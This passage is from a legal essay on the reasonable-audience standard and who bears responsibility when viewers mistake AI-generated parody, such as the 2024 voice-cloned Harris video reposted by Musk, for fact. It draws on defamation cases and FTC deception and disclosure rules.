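# The reasonable-audience standard and who bears responsibility for recognizing generated fiction

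## What is at issue: a parody video that lost its label

The reasonable-audience standard is a legal test for deciding what a publication means. In its classic form, a court asks how a sensible reader or viewer would understand the publication, rather than polling the people who saw it. Defamation law relies on this test, consumer and trade mark law use related ones, and legislators have recently written it into statutes on AI-made media. The test matters most for satire, parody, hyperbole, fiction and other nonliteral content, whose makers do not assert its literal message. Such content works only when somebody recognizes it as nonliteral. Generative AI makes recognition harder because one person with a laptop can now produce sound and pictures of invented events that pass for a recording. Such material is *generated fiction* when its maker does not offer it as a true record. People disagree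 about whether the maker, those who passed it on, the company behind the tool or platform, or the audience itself should be responsible when the audience fails to recognize it.

### The Harris video

A two-minute video from the 2024 US presidential campaign illustrates most of what is in dispute. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and the likely Democratic nominee. He based it on her real campaign launch advertisement. According to *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the fake kept many of the original's images and its "Harris for President" branding, added authentic clips of Harris, and replaced her voice-over with an AI clone. The cloned voice calls Harris a "diversity hire",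 thanks Joe Biden for having "exposed his senility", and says she does not know "the first thing about running the country". Kohls told Scripps News that the video took him around 12 hours to make and that he meant it to be funny.

Kohls also labelled the video a parody. Judge John Mendez gave its title as "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), and the Associated Press confirmed that Kohls had disclosed the parody on both YouTube and X from the beginning.

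Elon Musk, who owns X, put the video on his own account the same day without its label, adding the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. Most accounts say that he "shared" or "reposted" it, but Scripps News noted that he published it as a new post instead of using the repost function, which would have included Kohls's own text. A copy like this, circulating without its label or its original setting, is a *stripped repost*.

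Kohls had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube. Musk's post reached a far larger audience. Judge Mendez, taking the figure from Kohls's complaint, put it at over 100 million views. An early version of the Associated Press story, *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024), gave 123 million, and the later version gave 130 million, a number that came from X. The three figures are consistent with a count that was still rising. They count views, so they don't show that 130 million people watched two minutes of video with the sound on. In a case about Minnesota's deepfake law, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted evidence that users had retweeted the video more than 240,000 times (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, a legal blog).

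By late Sunday, 28 July, Musk had made clear that the video was satire. He pinned Kohls's original post to his profile and, as Euronews (2024) reported, shared the video again with the creator's parody caption. Some participants in X's community notes, which let users add context to each other's posts, proposed labelling Musk's first post as manipulated. That post had by far the larger audience, but it still had no label when the Associated Press reported on it, even after Musk had acknowledged the joke elsewhere. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that a video like this should be illegal. Lawsuits over the deepfake laws that followed have put many of these facts on the court record.

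### Meaning, belief and blame

The dispute over the video involves at least three questions that require different kinds of evidence, but people argued as though there were only one.

One question is what the video means, and the evidence is the video itself and its setting. Kohls maintained that it was obviously parody, with or without a label. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025), filed for Kohls and the other plaintiffs in his California case by Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, concedes that someone may have missed the joke but argues that the test is what a reasonable person understands. But the same two minutes of footage may mean something different without Kohls's title. The Eighth Circuit allowed Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, to challenge Minnesota's law because she had reshared the video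 with no label or disclaimer, and a reasonable person could believe that the bare video showed Harris really speaking.

How viewers understood the video is a question of fact about its actual audience. Two people quoted by the Associated Press gave opposite answers, and neither cited a survey. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought most people would not believe that the voice was Harris's. Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, was certain that most would. The legal arguments don't settle the question either, because they served each side's interests in court. To challenge a deepfake law, Kohls had to show that it might reach him, so in his Minnesota case the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) stressed that commenters had taken the video as factual and that fact-checkers had issued alerts. California, defending its own law, first told the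 court that a voter could have concluded that the video was real, and later argued that parody mostly falls outside the law because it does not purport to be authentic. Judge Mendez found in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that ordinary people had mistaken videos by Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs for authentic ones, but the finding does not show what share of viewers did.

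A third question is who is responsible when viewers take a parody as real. Kohls made a convincing voice clone and labelled it. Musk shared the video without the label. X had a policy against synthetic media likely to deceive, with an exception for satire that does not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media", and left the post as it was. Farid thought that the companies selling voice-cloning tools should do more to prevent harmful uses. The Council on Foreign Relations treated the episode as a test of whether technology companies can regulate themselves, with some irony, since Musk had apparently broken his own platform's rule. Viewers could also have looked for the source themselves. The answers to the other two questions don't settle who is responsible. Someone can hold that the video was plainly parody, that many people were fooled anyway, and that Kohls owes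 them nothing.

### Fiction, and things that resemble it

Kohls put false words in Harris's mouth but, on his account, did not lie. Philosophers of fiction have explained how that is possible. A liar asserts what he believes to be false and wants his hearer to believe it. John Searle, in "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975), held that a fiction writer only pretends to assert, under shared conventions that suspend the ordinary commitment to truth. Gregory Currie, in *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), argued that the author intends the audience to make-believe the story, and to do so because they recognize that intention. For Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), a work of fiction is a prop whose function is to prompt certain imaginings, much as a tree stump serves as a bear in a children's game.

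On this view, a writer of fiction invites people to imagine something, while a liar asserts that it is so, and the invitation fails if nobody recognizes it. Walton gives the maker's intention less weight than Currie does, which could matter for the stripped repost. If the maker's intention decides what counts as fiction, the video was still fiction on Musk's page, but if its function among the people using it decides, a copy that circulates as news is perhaps no longer fiction for them. Satirists do assert something. Kohls's video conveys his serious opinion that Harris was a poor candidate, but he did not assert that she said so herself.

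Similar cases can be classified by whether the maker intended people to believe the literal content and whether someone who looked could have found cues that it was fiction.

Satire and parody both come with cues that the maker doesn't want to be believed literally. Satire criticizes by ridicule or exaggeration, while parody does so by imitating the style of a particular person, work or outlet. Kohls's video is a parody used for satire. Judge Mendez noticed that if parody by definition copies a characteristic style, then much digital parody will look authentic, and a rule against authentic-looking fakes will catch it. A good voice clone makes a parody better, but it removes the cue an audience gets from seeing that a stage impressionist is not the candidate.

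A hoaxer wants to be believed, at least for a time, and may leave cues for attentive people to notice. On 1 April 1957, the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast a film of a Swiss family harvesting spaghetti from trees, and the date was a cue that the film was a hoax.

A *deepfake* is a realistic image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI, that people could take for an authentic record. The term applies whatever the maker's purpose, so the Harris video is both a deepfake and a parody. A deceptive deepfake is one whose maker wants people to believe it and leaves out cues that it is fake. The standard American example, which opens the California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), is a January 2024 robocall in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the Democratic primary. The call appeared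 to come from a number belonging to a former chair of the state party. A political consultant had paid for the call, which contained no joke.

Musk's post is hard to place in any of these categories because one test depends on a person's intention and the other on the cues in a particular copy. Kohls's intention was the same on Monday as it had been on Friday, but the copy most people saw had lost its clearest cue. There is also little sign that Musk meant to deceive anyone, since his laughing emoji was itself a cue, though a weak one.

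### Cues, labels and the four links

"Label" can mean several different things. A *genre cue* is a feature of the content or its setting that signals that it is not literal, such as absurd detail, a comic tone or a known satirical outlet. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site that joined Kohls's California lawsuit, uses the tagline "Fake news you can trust". A *disclaimer* is an explicit statement by the maker or provider that content is not factual, is satire or may be wrong, such as the word PARODY in Kohls's title. An *AI label* is a notice, visible to viewers, that someone generated or altered the content with AI, such as "made with AI" under a video. It describes how the content was made, not whether it is true. Both the robocall and an honest documentary with a synthetic narrator could have carried one accurately. A *machine-readable marking* is a watermark or metadata that software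 can detect but viewers normally cannot see, such as SynthID, which Google embeds in the output of its generative models. It informs viewers only if a program detects it and displays a notice.

Judge Mendez closed his 2025 order by quoting the Supreme Court: "every person must be his own watchman for truth". This is the American constitutional form of the audience-burden view. It partly reflects distrust of government, but it is also a claim about how viewers are protected. That claim holds only if the copy they see contains cues, they notice the cues, they understand from them that the depicted event did not happen, and that understanding prevents the harm.

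Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four links holds for 90 percent of the viewers who got past the one before it. Then about 66 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) get through all four, and a third drop out somewhere. Much smaller failure rates would still matter with an audience like Musk's, where 1 percent of views is 1.3 million. But viewers who drop out are not necessarily harmed. A viewer may miss every cue and still reject the video because she knows that candidates do not insult themselves in their own advertisements, or she may scroll on without caring. Getting through all four links is enough to protect a viewer but is not necessary, so the 66 percent is a minimum for the share who avoid harm.

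The Harris case raised doubts about each link. On presence, California's lawyers argued that a notice inside the video would have stayed with every shared copy, whereas a title is easily lost. On noticing, Kohls's side gave the awkward example of Donald Trump, who once retweeted a Babylon Bee article about Twitter shutting down its network as if it were real news. Either the tagline on the Bee's website didn't help him or he ignored it.

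Weissman's argument is strongest on whether viewers would understand that the video was parody. He expected people to believe it because it fit what was already circulating about Harris. Minnesota's own expert, whom Kohls's lawyers quoted, wrote that viewers are less likely to question a deepfake that matches their expectations. Absurd details signal parody only to viewers who find them absurd. A voter who already thought Harris unqualified might hear the line about not knowing how to run the country as a gaffe or a confession.

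Farid doubted the last link, although he was the optimist about belief. He said that even if most people know the voice is not Harris's, it makes the words more powerful. California's lawyers went further and called political deepfakes "sticky", meaning that they keep affecting viewers after being debunked. Experiments can test these claims. If they are right, a viewer can do everything a court expects of the reasonable viewer and still come away thinking less of Harris. That would not settle whether the law should count this as harm, since lowering people's opinion of politicians is a large part of the purpose of political satire.

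## The reasonable reader in defamation law

Defamation is the civil wrong of damaging a person's reputation by publishing something false about them. A parodist knowingly publishes false statements and usually hopes they will make the target look worse, so a parody read literally comes close to libel. Judges in the United States and England avoid treating parody as libel by deciding what a reasonable reader would take a publication to mean before they ask whether it is true.

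### How a judge applies the test

In American defamation law, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant published a false and defamatory statement about him to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm resulted. The judge first considers whether the publication states a fact about the plaintiff.

The judge reads the publication as a whole, rather than isolating the sentences the plaintiff complains of, and considers its context: the type of outlet, the genre, the outlet's record of similar pieces, and any public controversy readers would have known about. The judge then asks whether a reasonable reader could understand the publication as stating actual facts about the plaintiff. If not, the claim fails, often before either side has collected evidence. If the meaning is doubtful, a jury decides it, and the case moves on to falsity and fault. Lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges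 observe in Chambers' *Defamation by Context* (2026) that many recent American cases depend on this threshold question.

The word "could" favours plaintiffs on paper, because a publisher wins early only if the judge rules out every reasonable factual reading. In practice, courts have assumed that the reasonable reader has enough patience and general knowledge to recognize most jokes.

Erickson and Bunker, in *You Can't Be Serious*, a law review article on nonliteral speech, trace the wording of the reasonable-reader test to *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982). In 1979 the magazine *Penthouse* published a story about a Miss Wyoming whose sexual skills make men float off the ground. The real Miss Wyoming sued and convinced a jury that readers took the character to be her. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict. It held that the test was whether readers could reasonably understand the story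 as describing actual facts about the plaintiff or events in which she took part, regardless of whether the magazine called it fiction or humor. Because the story described levitation, the court concluded that they could not.

The jury in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* was given the same wording. In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock liqueur advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, recalls his "first time" as a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom said the ad was not to be taken seriously. The jury found that nobody could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts and rejected the libel claim, but still awarded Falwell $200,000 for emotional distress. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover for emotional distress caused by such a publication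 unless it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

In *Hustler v. Falwell*, the Supreme Court accepted the jury's finding that the parody could not reasonably be understood as stating facts. It then held that a public figure who loses a libel claim on that ground cannot recover for emotional distress instead. Chief Justice Rehnquist also refused to make an exception for "outrageous" parody, because jurors would then be applying their own tastes. People often cite the case as protecting parody from libel suits, but the libel claim had already failed before the jury.

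Two years later, the Court applied the test in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), and the publisher lost. An Ohio sports columnist had written that anyone who attended a wrestling meet knew that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about it. In a companion case, Ohio's highest court thought the heading "TD Says" would show "even the most gullible reader" that the column was opinion, and added that sports pages are a traditional home for invective. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that the First Amendment contains no separate privilege for opinion. Writing "in my opinion John Jones is a liar" can do Jones as much damage as writing "John Jones is a liar." The Constitution does protect statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person. But the column contained no such loose or hyperbolic language, so a reasonable factfinder could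 read it as an accusation of perjury.

Justice Brennan agreed with nearly all of the majority's rule but dissented because he thought a reasonable reader would understand the column differently. Judges applying the same test to the same text have repeatedly disagreed in this way since.

### The six-year-old in handcuffs

In 1999 Darlene Whitten, a judge in Denton County, Texas, ordered the detention of a thirteen-year-old who had written a violent Halloween story for homework. He spent five days in custody. The *Dallas Observer*, an alternative weekly, responded with a made-up news report, "Stop the madness", in which Whitten jails a six-year-old for a book report on Maurice Sendak's *Where the Wild Things Are*. Whitten and the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, sued for libel.

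The article had fooled people. Some readers posted complaints calling for both officials to lose their jobs, and others told the officials directly that their conduct was "sickening". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that a radio talk-show host and a university newspaper had also believed the article.

The trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and the Texas Court of Appeals agreed in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks*. The court thought a reasonable reader could believe the article, which ran under the heading "News" without a disclaimer, beside a notice congratulating its author on a journalism award. The article included a photograph of a real child and quotations from the officials a reporter would have called. A real arrest over a homework assignment had also just taken place in the same town.

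The Supreme Court of Texas, in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004), reversed that decision and ended the case. It went through the article and found cues nearly everywhere:

- The caption under the photograph asks whether handcuffs come that small.
- Officers shackle the girl because of a disciplinary record that includes spraying a boy with pineapple juice and sitting on her feet.
- Judge Whitten calls any implication of violence at school "reason enough for panic and overreaction".
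- Isaacks has considered trying the child as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits".
- Governor George W. Bush detects sexual overtones in the picture book.
- A religious group has the acronym GOOF.
- The six-year-old defends Salinger and Twain.

The court also relied on the paper's irreverent tone, its earlier spoofs, and a local controversy that readers would have recognized. It said a disclaimer would have helped but is only one signal among many.

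The court did not dispute that some readers had missed all this. It said that satire will "inevitably" mislead some people, and listed some who had been fooled by *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Among them was a Beijing daily that reported as news that the US Congress was threatening to leave Washington unless it got a new Capitol with a retractable roof. But the reasonable reader "is no dullard", a phrase the court borrowed from California, and her views can't be determined by polling real readers. Somebody who forms a view after a sentence or two doesn't count as reasonable. The court said the hypothetical reader doesn't have the lapses in reasonableness that intelligent people sometimes have.

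Because of that last point, almost no evidence about actual readers can contradict the court's view of the hypothetical reader. If the article fools a careful, well-read person, the court can say that she read it unreasonably on that occasion. Yet a trial judge and three appeal judges had concluded that a reasonable reader could take the article as fact, after reading all of it and hearing lawyers for both sides explain it. It is hard to call their view unreasonable. The Supreme Court replied that they had "underestimated" the reader. It cited no facts about readers to support this, so the reply makes more sense as a decision about how much care a satirist may expect from an audience than as a factual claim. That raises the question of whether the standard should be normative or descriptive.

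Readers' actual confusion could still matter, but only in proving fault. Every satirist would meet the actual malice standard if it were applied literally, because satirists know their stories are false. The Texas court therefore asked whether the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded, that readers could reasonably take the article as fact. In the paper's favor, its staff swore that they had considered a prank that would fool readers, but chose to write something outrageous enough to let them in on the joke. They also swore that they had picked a six-year-old because nobody can detain a child that young. When the editor learned that some readers believed the story, she labelled the online version as satire, which the court treated as evidence of good faith.

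### The recalled book

*Farah v. Esquire Magazine* applied the rule to a subtler piece. In May 2011, Joseph Farah published a book by Jerome Corsi arguing that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. The next day, *Esquire*'s politics blog reported that Farah was recalling and pulping all 200,000 copies. About ninety minutes later, the magazine added a note "for those who didn't figure it out yet" saying it had "committed satire". According to Farah and Corsi, customers had already asked for refunds and bookshops had begun to pull the book. The two men sued for more than $100 million.

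In *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case. It gave most weight to the substance of the story. Farah led the movement that doubted Obama's birth certificate and had kept promoting the book after the White House released the certificate three weeks earlier, so the court found a sudden change of heart "inconceivable". The court also pointed to details in the article, which credits Corsi with an earlier book about a moon landing cover-up, quotes Farah as saying "There is no book", and quotes a source swearing in a way no ordinary news report would print. The exclamatory headline parodied the style of Farah's own website, and the siren above it came from the Drudge Report, a sensational news site. The court assumed that the blog's readers knew about the birth certificate dispute and about *Esquire*'s earlier satires, including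 "Sex Tips from Donald Rumsfeld". Farah himself had immediately recognized the post as a parody, though he thought it a poor one.

The court followed Texas on confused readers and went slightly further. It said that satire, by its nature, is not something everyone gets immediately. The English church establishment at first welcomed Daniel Defoe's mock-serious pamphlet against religious dissenters, and newspapers in two countries reprinted as news a speech that Benjamin Franklin had invented for an unwed mother. The test is whether the hypothetical reasonable reader could be misled "after time for reflection", so her considered view matters more than her first reaction. The court also said that *Esquire* should not suffer for publishing a correction. *The Risks of Defamation on Blogs, Twitter, and Facebook* (Justia's Verdict, 2013) distinguishes the reasonable reader from the average one,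 who might not be reasonable. Courts don't always make this distinction, and judges in several of the parody cases that Texas relied on wrote about the "average reader".

The court's reader in *Farah* also knows a lot. She follows the blog, knows Farah's views, recognizes the siren and remembers when the White House released the certificate. The court could assume this knowledge because it treated the blog's followers as the intended audience. It said less about the booksellers, who, according to the plaintiffs, had acted on the story without following the blog.

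### Readers who see only the picture

English law deals with skimming readers more bluntly, through the *single meaning rule*. People may understand a publication differently, but in libel it has one meaning, the one the ordinary reasonable reader would take from the whole of it.

The leading case arose from a story in the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, about a computer game that put the faces of two actors from the Australian soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of models in pornographic poses. The paper printed two of the images under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?", using the names of the actors' characters. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the article explained that the actors were unwitting victims of the game's makers. The actors' lawyers accepted that anyone who read the whole article would understand this. But according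 to *No libel action against defamatory photographs* (Tan, 1994), they argued that many people would not read beyond the photographs and headlines.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim in 1995. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers Ltd*, Lord Bridge called it "quite unacceptable" to base a libel claim on headlines and photographs alone because some readers look at nothing else. Some readers of a Sunday tabloid probably do read that way, but under the single meaning rule that made no difference. Lord Nicholls agreed with the result but warned that newspapers printing defamatory headlines are "playing with fire", because an ordinary reader might not notice a correction further down the article, in which case it would not cure the headline. His warning is more useful than the holding for generated images, which can be shared without their captions, whereas the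 text that cured the *Neighbours* pictures was printed beside them on the same page.

In *Gillick v British Broadcasting Corporation* (1995), the English Court of Appeal asked what a programme would mean to "the ordinary reasonable viewer watching the programme once". This viewer is neither naive nor unduly suspicious, and may indulge in some loose thinking. The standard is less demanding than the D.C. Circuit's, which gives the reader time to reflect. A single viewing is also closer to how people watch a video on a phone.

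Newspaper satire still fares well in English defamation cases. In 2008 Elton John sued the *Guardian* over a spoof diary, written in his voice, which suggested that his charity ball was extravagant and that the charity received only what was left over. Mr Justice Tugendhat ruled that the words could not be understood as making that serious allegation. The diary ran in the paper's weekend magazine under a byline that was plainly not John's, and a reasonable reader would expect a real exposé of a charity to be written seriously and to appear in the news pages. The "News" heading that troubled the Texas Court of Appeals was the same kind of cue, but it suggested that the piece was factual.

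### A satirist who lost

A decade earlier an Australian court had ruled against a far more absurd parody. Simon Hunt, a satirist who performed as Pauline Pantsdown, rearranged recordings of the politician Pauline Hanson into a song, "Backdoor Man", in which she seems to boast about her sexual habits and link herself to the Ku Klux Klan. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation's (ABC) youth radio station played it in 1997. Hanson obtained an injunction, and in 1998 Queensland's Court of Appeal refused to lift it. The ABC argued that the song was satire and at worst vulgar abuse. The judges thought listeners could find grossly offensive imputations about Hanson in it, and the chief justice called it an effort at "cheap denigration". Because this was an interim order, no jury decided what the song meant.

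Recognizing that Hanson never sang those words is different from recognizing that the song makes no factual claim about her. A listener can know that somebody spliced the tape and still take the song as a hint about her private life. The Queensland court separated the two points, though its judges may also have missed the joke. American courts would probably have found that the song's absurdity settled both, as it did in Falwell's case, where the First Amendment also protected the parody. Of the cases here, Hanson's is the closest to a modern voice clone, since the song was made from recordings of her own voice.

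In 2024 a Berlin court barred the Centre for Political Beauty, an art collective, from spreading a fabricated video in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz announces a bid to ban the far-right party Alternative for Germany. Because the federal government sued in its own interest, rather than Scholz suing over his reputation, the case reveals little about how a German court would define the reasonable viewer in a libel suit.

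### Why a parodist wants to be believed for a moment

American judges excuse early confusion partly because they think parody depends on it. *The Onion* made the fullest case for this in a 2022 brief to the US Supreme Court supporting Anthony Novak. In 2016, Novak had set up a fake Facebook page for the police department of Parma, Ohio, with posts that included a job advertisement discouraging minorities from applying. Police arrested him and jailed him for four days, and a jury later acquitted him. He sued the officers, but a federal appeals court held that they were immune, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2023. The brief did not help Novak, but it explains the reasoning behind the case law better than most of the opinions do.

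*The Onion* argued that a parodist copies the exact form of the thing he mocks, such as a news report or a police notice, so that the reader takes it seriously at first. The content then becomes harder to believe until the reader realizes it is parody, and the humor comes partly from having been taken in. A disclaimer at the top would spoil this effect because the reader would know from the start that the piece was parody. The Texas court had quoted a similar idea from California, that parody exists "to catch the reader off guard at first glance".

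If this is right, evidence that readers were briefly confused shows only that the parody was well made, and a court that held it against the publisher would be penalizing skill. I find this convincing for readers who stay to the end, but less so for those who leave before they recognize the parody, whom *The Onion* had little reason to discuss. Novak prolonged the confusion by deleting comments that told visitors the page was fake and by copying the real department's warning about it onto his own page. The appeals court doubted whether the First Amendment clearly protected those acts, as opposed to the jokes.

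### Plausible statements that nobody means literally

The cases so far have mostly relied on absurdity, but some nonliteral statements are not absurd. Erickson and Bunker call them "plausible nonliteral assertions." The literal meaning of these statements is believable, but the audience understands them in another way.

One of their examples comes from the film *American Hustle* (2013), in which a scatterbrained character who has just set fire to a microwave insists that microwaves take the nutrition out of food, and says she read it in an article by Paul Brodeur. Brodeur is a real science journalist who had written critically about microwaves, but he had never made that claim. Her line isn't exaggerated and doesn't satirize him, and nothing else in it signals that the claim is invented. A California court still ruled for the filmmakers in 2016 because of cues outside the line, namely that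 the film is a farce and the character is obviously unreliable.

In *Knievel v. ESPN* (2005), the motorcycle stuntman Evel Knievel and his wife sued over a photograph on an extreme sports website. It showed him with his arms around his wife and another woman, and the caption read "you're never too old to be a pimp". A federal appeals court considered the site's young audience and held that they would take "pimp" as a compliment. Judge Bea objected that a court has to consider "not only who was targeted, but who was hit".

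In *Fikes v. Furst* (2003), New Mexico's highest court went furthest toward relying on the actual audience. An anthropologist had told colleagues that a rival's university had "disowned" the rival. Only a few people had heard the remarks, so the lawyers could question them under oath, and they testified that academics in the field talked this way. The court accepted their evidence and ruled that the rival had not proved defamation. It let the actual audience decide the meaning, which the Texas court would not allow a year later. The difference may be only practical, since nobody can question every reader of a newspaper, but *Fikes* still suggests that evidence about real audiences can be relevant in principle.

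Erickson and Bunker would make the plaintiff prove that the speaker's intended audience took the statement as fact. This would let speakers judge their risk before publishing, but it would disadvantage anyone whose reputation suffers among people outside that audience. Judge Bea's objection grows stronger as copying gets easier.

### What realistic video does to the cues

The test is not limited to text, but the cues from these cases carry over to generated video unevenly. Absurd content carries over best. A candidate who calls herself a "diversity hire" in her own advertisement is acting as much against her known views as Farah would be in pulping his own book. Under the reasoning in *Farah*, that alone strongly supports treating Kohls's video as a parody.

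Stylistic cues mostly disappear in generated media. *Hustler*'s advertisement was a crude imitation, and the *Esquire* post swore in a way that no news report would. A good voice clone has no such flaws unless its maker adds them. Texas judges already disagreed about a single authentic photograph, which the Court of Appeals thought added realism, while the state Supreme Court concentrated on its silly caption. A generated video conveys most of its content through picture and voice, and it may have no caption.

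A video's setting helps viewers interpret it only while the video stays where its maker posted it. Followers of *Esquire*'s blog knew what it usually published, and weekend readers of the *Guardian* knew they were not reading the news pages. When a video is reposted without such context, a court has to decide again how a reasonable reader would understand it, as the Eighth Circuit did with the bare Harris video. The Weil lawyers advise clients who make creative work to preserve the signals of commentary in later promotional material too. They mention the musician Afroman, who turned real footage of a police raid on his home into comic songs, so that viewers could tell from the singing how to take it. An Ohio jury rejected the deputies' claims against him in March 2026.

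Courts could respond by expecting more of the viewer. Once everybody knows that software can fake a video, a judge might hold that a reasonable person no longer takes footage as proof without checking its source. That would protect satirists, but it would also protect people who make deceptive fakes and leave those they portray with little remedy. A court would then need another way to tell satire from deception, presumably the maker's intention or a disclaimer. The court relied heavily on disclaimers in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia case about a chatbot's invented accusation.

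The hardest videos to judge will be plausible and undramatic. Suppose somebody parodies Judge Whitten with a generated clip in which she gives a teenager ten days' detention and a short, pompous lecture. The clip resembles what she really did, and it has no acronym, no pineapple juice and no six-year-old quoting Salinger. Viewers who know the maker's other work may find it very funny. Everyone else would need to see the maker's name or a label to recognize it as parody.

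## Consumer and trade mark law, where confusion is measured

When the Supreme Court of Texas decided what the *Dallas Observer*'s spoof meant, it gave no weight to the readers who had believed it. In disputes over advertisements and trade marks, evidence from people like them is routine. Lawyers on both sides hire survey firms to show the disputed item to a few hundred shoppers, then argue over the percentages. Judges and officials still refer to a reasonable consumer, but they often accept surveys of real consumers as evidence of what that person would think.

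### From the credulous to the significant minority

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates American advertising under a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Courts at first let it protect even very gullible consumers. Between 1934 and 1939, a New York company sold about a million dollars' worth of Rejuvenescence Cream, a make-up base that it claimed would give skin the texture of youth. When the FTC ordered it to stop, the company argued that no straight-thinking person could believe the claim. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that argument in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), saying that the law protects the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous".

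No customer testified, though, and nobody measured how many people believed the claim. The FTC relied on a dermatologist, who thought the average woman had heard so much about vitamins and hormones that she might believe the cream was a modern miracle. The court held that the FTC didn't have to prove actual deception, because a "capacity to deceive" was enough. The 1944 standard protected real people, including credulous ones, but relied on an expert's guess about what they would believe. Few satirists could meet it, since some people always take satire literally.

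The FTC later narrowed the standard itself. In a 1963 case it said that advertisers are not liable for every misconception among the foolish, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Twenty years later, with two commissioners dissenting, the FTC (1983) set out its current test in the Deception Statement, a letter to a congressman. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

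According to a footnote, a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough for deception. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. In theory, this resembles the defamation question of whether a reasonable reader *could* take a statement as fact. In practice, the FTC treats survey evidence that many people read an advertisement in a certain way as evidence that the reading is reasonable, an inference the Texas court refused to make.

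The FTC also adjusts the reasonable consumer to the audience a seller targets. It judges advertising for a supposed cure aimed at the terminally ill by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill person, who may be especially open to exaggerated promises. It judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. The D.C. Circuit made a similar adjustment when it assumed that *Esquire*'s reader knew what the blog's regular followers knew, but its adjustment helped the publisher. Under the FTC's approach, a seller who targets a vulnerable audience has to be more careful.

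The Deception Statement contains no percentage for a "significant minority". The number lawyers cite comes from the Sixth Circuit's *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973). From December 1967 to May 1968, Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and told buyers they would get a safe tire no matter how little they paid. In the company's own survey of tire buyers, 15.3 percent thought this meant either that every tire was safe no matter how it was used or that every tire was free of defects. Firestone pointed out that a large majority had understood a more modest claim. The court said it was hard to overturn the FTC's finding if the advertisement had misled "15% (or 10%) of the buying public".

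That sentence does not set a threshold. The court owed great deference to the FTC's judgment, and the advertisement concerned safety. The judges did not have to decide whether they would themselves have found an advertisement deceptive if it misled 15 percent of buyers, let alone 10. But they accepted that an advertiser can break the law even when about 85 percent of buyers understand its claim correctly.

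The FTC can often work out an implied claim without a survey by reading the whole advertisement, and it asks for outside evidence when the meaning is unclear. In one case its staff alleged that buyers of unmarked souvenirs in Alaska assumed that Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The Commission dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this.

The FTC's nearest equivalent to nonliteral content is *puffery*, obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, which it generally doesn't pursue. Whether a claim qualifies depends on how consumers respond to it, whatever the advertiser says he meant. One seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody understands "miracle" literally. The FTC agreed that people use the word loosely but found that, alongside his other grossly exaggerated claims, the word would make buyers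 more likely to think the antenna was superior.

### What counts as a clear disclosure

A disclaimer protects an advertiser only if consumers are likely to notice and understand it. In the Deception Statement, the FTC required qualifying disclosures to be legible and understandable, and warned that fine print may not correct a misleading claim because many reasonable consumers don't read a whole advertisement. It relied on an earlier case against a supermarket chain, in which the hearing examiner found that "very few if any" readers would bother to read the small type. By this standard, the small print under *Hustler*'s liqueur advertisement would have counted for little.

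The FTC's current wording, in its 2023 Endorsement Guides, is more exact. A "clear and conspicuous" disclosure is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. It must be visual if the claim is visual, audible if the claim is audible, and both if the claim is both. On social media it should be unavoidable. The guides govern paid recommendations and don't apply to political video, but by their standard the word PARODY in the title of Kohls's Harris video would be a poor disclosure, because the false words were in the soundtrack.

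On two points, the FTC's position is nearly the opposite of that in the defamation cases. The House of Lords refused to base a libel on readers who look only at headlines and photographs. The FTC assumes that reasonable consumers may do that, so accurate text may not correct a false headline. *The Onion* defended briefly fooling readers before the joke becomes clear, whereas the FTC holds that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Sellers usually gain something by briefly fooling people, such as a visit to the shop.

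### Europe's average consumer

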